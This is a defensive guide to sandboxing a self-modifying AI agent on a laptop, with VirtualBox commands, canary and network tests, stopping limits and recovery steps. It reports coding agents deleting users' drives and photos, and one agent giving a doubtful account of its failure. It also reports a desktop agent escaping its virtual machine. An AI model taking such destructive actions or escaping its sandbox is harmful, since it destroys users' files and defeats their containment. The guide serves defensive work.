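In VS Code, a folder inherits trust from the folder above it, so an experiment stored inside a trusted `projects` folder opens with everything enabled. The editor also automatically trusts a running Docker container that the user attaches to, on the assumption that the user already trusts that environment. This assumption is wrong for a container with a self-modifying agent inside. Restricted Mode can't stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed.

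VS Code warns that once a user trusts a folder, the project's settings can start MCP servers without another prompt. These servers are programs that give an AI agent extra tools.

The safest way to review a candidate on the host is to open only `changes.diff`, in a plain text viewer. A reviewer who needs to search the whole project or run its tests can use a virtual machine that holds no credentials. They should also run commands such as `pip install` and `pytest` there, because both can run code from the project, and an editor's Restricted Mode doesn't affect commands typed in a separate window.

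## Running such an agent on a personal computer

Someone who tries a self-modifying agent for the first time will probably use their own laptop. The precautions are the same as on a server, but a laptop often holds private or irreplaceable files and is already signed in to its owner's accounts.

### What an everyday account can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Unless its user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file that the user can, according to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, from Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products, also lists passwords, browser history and cookies among the data OpenClaw can access.

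None of the access in this table requires an administrator's password.

| Within reach | What could go wrong | Why a familiar protection may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and photos | The agent deletes them or sends them to a stranger | Files deleted from a command line usually skip the recycle bin |
| Synchronised folders | A deletion spreads to other devices | The cloud copy follows the laptop's copy |
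| An attached backup drive | One command deletes the originals and the backup | Older versions are often on the same drive |
| Browser sessions | The agent acts as the owner on websites | The owner has already passed the two-factor login |
| Access keys | The agent changes servers or published code | A key's passphrase no longer matters once the owner has unlocked the key |
| Messaging accounts | The owner's contacts receive messages in their name | The app has already decrypted the messages on the laptop |
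| Other devices at home | The agent changes files on shared storage | The router's firewall mainly filters traffic from outside |

macOS asks for permission before an app opens the Documents or Desktop folder. But the permission belongs to the app, so once the owner has granted it to the terminal, programs started from the terminal have it too. Windows doesn't ask by default.

### How a deletion spreads

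Suppose an agent deletes a folder of 8,000 photos overnight. The synchronisation program sends the deletion to the cloud service like any other change. The service removes the folder from its current files, and the owner's phone and desktop computer then remove their copies. By morning the folder is gone from all three devices. A tablet that was switched off still has the photos but will delete them when it reconnects, so the owner should copy them before letting it go online.

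Most cloud storage services keep deleted files for a while. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users have 30 days to recover files deleted from iCloud Drive on any device. An overwritten file is harder to recover because it doesn't appear in the list of deleted files. Its owner needs a service or backup that keeps earlier versions.

If the agent deletes files, a backup program that makes an exact mirror will delete them from the backup too the next time it runs. A program that keeps dated versions is much safer, but only if the agent can't reach the backup drive, and the simplest way to prevent that is to unplug the drive.

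### Three losses

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity tried to clear a project's temporary files but ran the delete command on a user's whole D: drive. The user, Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was building a program that sorts photos by rating and had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin and he couldn't recover the files, but he had most of them on another drive. Google told The Register it was investigating. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, another user reports that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows 11 laptop in July 2026.

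Product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files in July 2025 while testing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that he asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last. The agent tried to undo this but failed.

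WinBuzzer doesn't report whether Gupta approved each command. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* quotes the agent's final message, which stated that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, the limits did not protect the files at risk, which were all inside that folder. The commenter doubted the agent's explanation because the equivalent Linux command would have returned an error, but Gupta was using Windows.

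In February 2026, investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while trying to rename it. The photos were not in the Trash, and *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* quotes Davidov as saying iCloud had already synchronised the new folder structure. Apple's support staff pointed him to the 30-day recovery feature, which restored the files.

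All three accounts come mainly from the users, and an agent's apology is poor evidence of what happened. But in each one the agent made an ordinary mistake during a task the user had requested, which can be explained without malice. None of these agents was rewriting its own code, but a self-modifying agent can make the same mistakes.

A sandbox containing only the sorting project would have protected Tassos's drive. To protect Gupta's files, the sandbox would also have needed to contain a copy of the project instead of the original.

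### Desktop containers and their hidden virtual machine

On Linux, Docker Engine runs containers on the computer's own kernel. Ordinary container images need a Linux kernel, so on Windows and macOS, Docker Desktop starts a Linux virtual machine and runs all the containers inside it. An agent that escapes its container on a Mac is therefore still inside this virtual machine, with a hypervisor between it and macOS.

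On Mac and Windows, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine. This may isolate an agent better than running containers directly on Linux, but the virtual machine needs access to the owner's files so that containers can mount them. Docker Desktop for Mac normally shares the whole `/Users` folder, which includes every home folder, and `/Volumes`, where external drives appear. A container sees only the folders mounted for it, but an agent that escapes into the virtual machine may be able to reach all the shared folders. The owner can shorten the list of shared folders in Docker Desktop's settings. The usual setup on Windows has no such list, because the virtual machine can already reach the Windows drives.

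The current version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux in a virtual machine, yet a program started there without a container can normally open the user's Windows files under `/mnt/c` and even start Windows programs. By default, an agent running directly in WSL can therefore delete the Documents folder about as easily as one running in Windows.

Cowork is also only partly isolated. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions, commands and code written by Claude run in a Linux virtual machine, while the main program that reads and writes files in connected folders runs directly on the laptop. If Cowork already worked this way in February 2026, the command that deleted the Davidovs' photos probably ran in a virtual machine and reached them through a shared folder. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that in July 2026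 the security firm Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could also get out of its local virtual machine and reach files on the Mac that the user had not shared.

Deliberately shared folders are a more common danger than sandbox escapes, because an agent can damage the files in them without exploiting a security flaw. Before a run, the owner should check which host folders are visible inside the sandbox, which are writable, and which synchronise with other devices or cloud storage. These details are more useful to know than whether the product is called a container or a virtual machine.

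### Six places to run the agent

The table starts with the least safe option.

| Place | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday account | Almost nothing | Everything in the first table |
| Second account without administrator rights | The owner's documents, browser and keys, if file permissions are set correctly | The shared kernel, the home network, and often external drives |
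| Hardened container | Everything not mounted or connected | The kernel on Linux; the hidden machine's shared folders on Windows and macOS |
| Virtual machine with no shared folders | The laptop's files and kernel | The home network, unless blocked, and any flaw in the hypervisor |
| Spare computer, wiped first | Everything on the main computer | The home network, unless the spare is on a separate one |
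| Rented machine with its own account | The main computer and the home network | The rented account's budget, and whatever the owner uploads |

A second operating-system account is free and takes five minutes to set up. It would limit the damage from a mistyped path, but it may not protect files on external drives, which often use a format that ignores file permissions. OpenClaw's documentation describes separate accounts, or separate hosts, as ways to divide users who don't trust each other. For code that nobody has read, a second account makes more sense as an addition to a container than as the only barrier. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announces an early preview of a lighter option, process isolation that limits which files and networks an agent's code can reach. A preview feature is a poor choice as the only protection for irreplaceable files.

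To wipe the spare computer, the owner erases the disk and reinstalls the operating system. They should then avoid signing in with their usual Apple, Google or Microsoft account, because syncing could restore the files they just removed. An old machine is often good enough if the model runs elsewhere. Perot and Chen report that PicoClaw, a small agent, works under gVisor on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer about the size of a bank card. *Using OpenClaw without getting hacked*, a blog post by the security vendor DefectDojo, suggests putting the separate machine on a guest network, which most home routers can create.

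A rented machine comes last in the table because it is separate from both the owner's files and their home, and is easy to delete. When connecting to it over SSH, the usual tool for remote command lines, the owner should leave agent forwarding off because it would let software on the rented machine use the laptop's keys while the connection is open. The "agent" here is an ordinary program that holds those keys.

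### What the guidance on OpenClaw recommends

Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer (*Running OpenClaw safely*, 2026). For evaluation, it recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device, with accounts made for the purpose and no sensitive data. It also recommends reinstalling the environment regularly, and immediately after any strange behaviour. IMDA prefers a dedicated device or a cloud machine.

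The two disagree somewhat about virtual machines. IMDA says that both virtual machines and Docker may provide inadequate isolation without further safeguards, but the reason it gives, that containers share the host's kernel, doesn't apply to virtual machines. Its advice to add network restrictions and separate accounts applies to both. The sources mostly agree about containers. DefectDojo considers Docker insufficient, and Microsoft notes in another post that containers alone often need hardening or a stronger sandbox against hostile code.

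This guidance is partly a response to problems that an offline self-modifying agent doesn't have. OpenClaw can read messages from strangers and install "skills" from a public marketplace, where the security firm Koi had found 824 malicious ones by mid-February 2026, according to IMDA. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw. On the other hand, anyone can inspect OpenClaw's published code, whereas a self-modifying agent runs new code that nobody has seen. The recommendation to use a virtual machine or separate device seems right for both.

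The documentation for Hyperagents on Mintlify gives similar advice and recommends no more than five generations when trying a new task or model. It also warns that each container receives a copy of the entire project folder, but its advice on protecting keys is incomplete. It suggests storing them in a file called `.env` and listing that file in `.gitignore`, which stops Git from saving the file but has no effect on Docker. If `.env` is in the project folder, Docker will copy the keys into the image unless a separate file, `.dockerignore`, excludes them.

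### Privacy, cost and graphics cards

People often cite privacy as a reason to run an agent locally. A local sandbox keeps files away from a server rental company, but if the model runs at a provider, the provider still receives whatever the agent puts in its requests. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, and Anthropic notes that it processes local files opened in such a session on its servers. All the data stays on the user's computer only if the model runs there too. For most experiments, it is easier to use public programming tasks and give the agent no private data, which largely removes the privacy argument against renting a machine.

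Renting is also cheap when the agent changes only its scaffold. At an assumed price of 10 cents an hour, a small server costs one dollar for a ten-hour night, or about 72 dollars a month if the owner forgets to delete it. A server with a powerful graphics card might cost 3 dollars an hour, or 30 dollars a night, which makes using a card the owner already has more attractive.

A sandbox can use the graphics card on some computers but not others. Containers on Linux can use an NVIDIA card, and so can containers in Docker Desktop on Windows, through its hidden virtual machine. Docker Desktop on a Mac doesn't give ordinary containers access to the graphics processor, so a Mac owner would have to run the model directly in macOS and let the agent call it through a relay. This keeps the agent's code in the sandbox, but the model server runs outside it and has to handle requests written by that code.

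Local models also need a lot of memory. The three main models in Perot and Chen's demonstration together occupied 173 gigabytes of graphics memory, while many laptops have 8 to 16. A small model may fit, but it will usually be worse at programming, so more of its edits will fail.

Ganesan shows that one person can combine a laptop with rented hardware. His work on fourteen problems took six days and cost about 180 dollars in model charges.

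A local container is defensible when the agent edits only code and text, its model isn't especially skilled at hacking, the only writable folder holds a copy of the experiment, and its only network connection is through a restricted relay. The owner should also have a recent backup on an unplugged drive and, on a Mac or Windows laptop, shorten the list of shared folders where possible. If any of these conditions isn't met, a virtual machine is worth the extra setup time, which is perhaps an hour.

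### Preparing an overnight run

Suppose the owner of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory wants to run five generations overnight. The agent edits only its scaffold and uses an inexpensive model hosted by a provider. Each version tries 20 small programming tasks. At an assumed four minutes per task, testing takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes of an eight-hour run for editing.

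The owner runs the hardened container inside a virtual machine. The controller and the relay run in the same virtual machine but outside the container. This also avoids a problem with Docker Desktop, where a relay on the laptop generally can't share a socket file with a container because the two run on different kernels.

In the evening, the owner:

1. backs up the laptop, opens one file from the backup to check that it works, and unplugs the drive
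2. quits the synchronisation program, so that any accident stays off the cloud copy until morning
3. creates a new project at the model provider with 10 dollars of prepaid credit and automatic top-up turned off
4. connects the laptop to the guest Wi-Fi and a power socket, and turns off sleep and automatic restarts
5. installs Linux and Docker in a new virtual machine called `agent-vm`, installs all updates, and shuts it down.

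Each of Ganesan's three autonomous runs cost slightly less than ten dollars. Prepaid credit is safer than a budget setting because, when a customer exceeds the budget, some providers send only a warning.

These commands, run on the laptop, are for VirtualBox 7:

```
VBoxManage modifyvm agent-vm --clipboard-mode=disabled --drag-and-drop=disabled
VBoxManage modifyvm agent-vm --nat-pf1 "ssh,tcp,127.0.0.1,2222,,22"
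VBoxManage showvminfo agent-vm
VBoxManage snapshot agent-vm take clean
```

The first command turns off the shared clipboard and drag-and-drop between the two systems. The second lets the laptop open an SSH connection to the virtual machine, so the owner can copy files in and out without a shared folder or giving the virtual machine a key to the laptop. The third command's output should show `<none>` for shared folders. The last command saves a clean state to return to. The owner then starts the machine and copies in the experiment and the new key.

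### Testing the sandbox before bed

Both IMDA and *Sandboxing Agent Code* recommend deliberately trying forbidden actions. A failed attempt proves little by itself, because every network test will appear to pass if the Wi-Fi is down. Each test therefore needs a comparison action that should succeed.

For the home folder, the owner creates an empty file called `canary-7341-laptop.txt` in the laptop's home folder and another called `canary-7341-vm.txt` in the virtual machine's. This command then searches the whole virtual machine:

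```
sudo find / -name 'canary-7341*' 2>/dev/null
```

It should print only the second file. If the first appears too, a folder from the laptop is visible. The same search inside the container, without `sudo`, should print nothing.

For the network, the owner saves this program as `nettest.py` in the workspace:

```
import socket
targets = [("1.1.1.1", 443), ("192.168.1.1", 80),
           ("10.0.2.2", 22), ("example.com", 443)]
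for host, port in targets:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), 5).close()
        print("REACHED", host)
    except OSError as error:
        print("failed", host, error)
```

The targets are a public server, a typical home router address (which the owner should replace with their own), the address VirtualBox normally uses for the laptop, and a website that requires a name lookup. The owner first runs the program in the virtual machine, where the public server and the website should be reachable. They then run it in the container, using the hardened command with `python nettest.py` as its last line. The three numerical addresses should fail with "Network is unreachable" and the website with a name resolution error. "Connection refused" is a bad result even though the program prints "failed", because it normally means that another computer received the request and answered.

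Two more tests take a few minutes. In the first, the owner sends the relay one permitted request and one for a model that isn't on the relay's list, which the relay should reject. In the second, the owner starts a container that only waits, gives it a one-minute limit, and checks that the controller stops it.

### Stopping conditions

IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, and suggests time limits or monitoring if people do so anyway. The owner therefore watches the whole first generation before going to bed, and sets several limits for the remaining generations.

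| The run stops when | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Eight hours have passed | The controller |
| Model calls have cost 10 dollars | The relay, then the prepaid credit |
| Five generations are complete | The controller |
| Four versions in a row can't edit code | The controller |
| Less than 5 gigabytes of disk space is free | The controller |
| The relay rejects a request for a forbidden service | The relay, which stops forwarding and alerts the controller |

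The fourth limit, on consecutive broken versions, has to allow for ordinary failures. Nearly half of the versions the Darwin Gödel Machine produced were broken. If failures are independent and occur at that rate, an agent that runs five generations a night would reach a limit of three in a row on about 23% of nights, and a limit of four on about 9%.

The controller could also crash, so the owner starts a timer on the laptop itself:

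```
sleep 30600 && VBoxManage controlvm agent-vm poweroff
```

This cuts the virtual machine's power after eight and a half hours. In Windows PowerShell, the first part of the command is `Start-Sleep 30600;` without the `&&`. The command-line window has to stay open. Because a sudden power cut can damage unfinished files, the controller saves the code, scores and logs after each generation. The logs need a permanent folder. IMDA notes that OpenClaw stores its logs by default in a temporary folder that is emptied whenever the computer restarts.

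### The next morning

The owner first checks which condition ended the run and compares the relay's record of spending with the provider's. A large difference could mean that something other than the relay used the key. They then read the edits and have the controller pack the code, scores and logs into one archive, which the laptop fetches:

```
scp -P 2222 runner@127.0.0.1:results.tar .
```

`runner` is the account name in the virtual machine. The archive should leave out the relay's folder, which contains the key. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for OpenClaw, where a backup includes the credentials if it covers the whole program folder rather than only the workspace. The owner keeps the archive out of synchronised folders and unpacks it only in a sandbox, because using the evolved agent elsewhere requires a separate review.

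To finish, the owner revokes the key and shuts down the virtual machine. If they plan another run, they return the machine to its clean state with the first of these commands. Otherwise they delete it with the second:

```
VBoxManage snapshot agent-vm restore clean
VBoxManage unregistervm agent-vm --delete
```

They delete the test file and check that their own folders look normal before restarting synchronisation and reconnecting the backup drive.

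### If something went wrong

If anything looks suspicious, the first step is to freeze the virtual machine without deleting it:

```
VBoxManage controlvm agent-vm savestate
```

This stops the agent and saves the contents of the machine's memory, which may help explain what happened. The owner then turns off the laptop's Wi-Fi and uses a phone to revoke the key. The next steps depend on how far the problem spread.

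If a problem seems to have stayed inside the virtual machine, such as a high bill or a rejected request, the owner can examine the logs without rushing. The owner should find the cause before starting another run, which should use the clean snapshot and a new key.

If files are missing from the laptop, the owner should keep it offline so the deletion can't spread. Saving new files could overwrite the missing ones, so the owner should use the laptop as little as possible. Recovery programs often fail on solid-state drives because these drives soon clear deleted data. The owner can use another device to look through the cloud service's deleted files and start restoring them before the recovery period ends. The backup drive should stay unplugged until the owner knows nothing harmful is still running.

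In the worst case, the owner finds evidence that the agent's code ran on the laptop itself, such as an unfamiliar program that starts with the computer or logins they don't recognise. They should then assume that someone may have copied everything in the first table. Using a different device, they change their email password first, since anyone with access to that account can reset most of their other passwords. They sign out of all sessions on important accounts, because a stolen browser session may keep working after a password change. They replace access keys, warn contacts about strange messages, and check the router and any shared storage for changed settings. Finally, they erase the laptop, reinstall the operating system, and restore documents from the backup made before the run.
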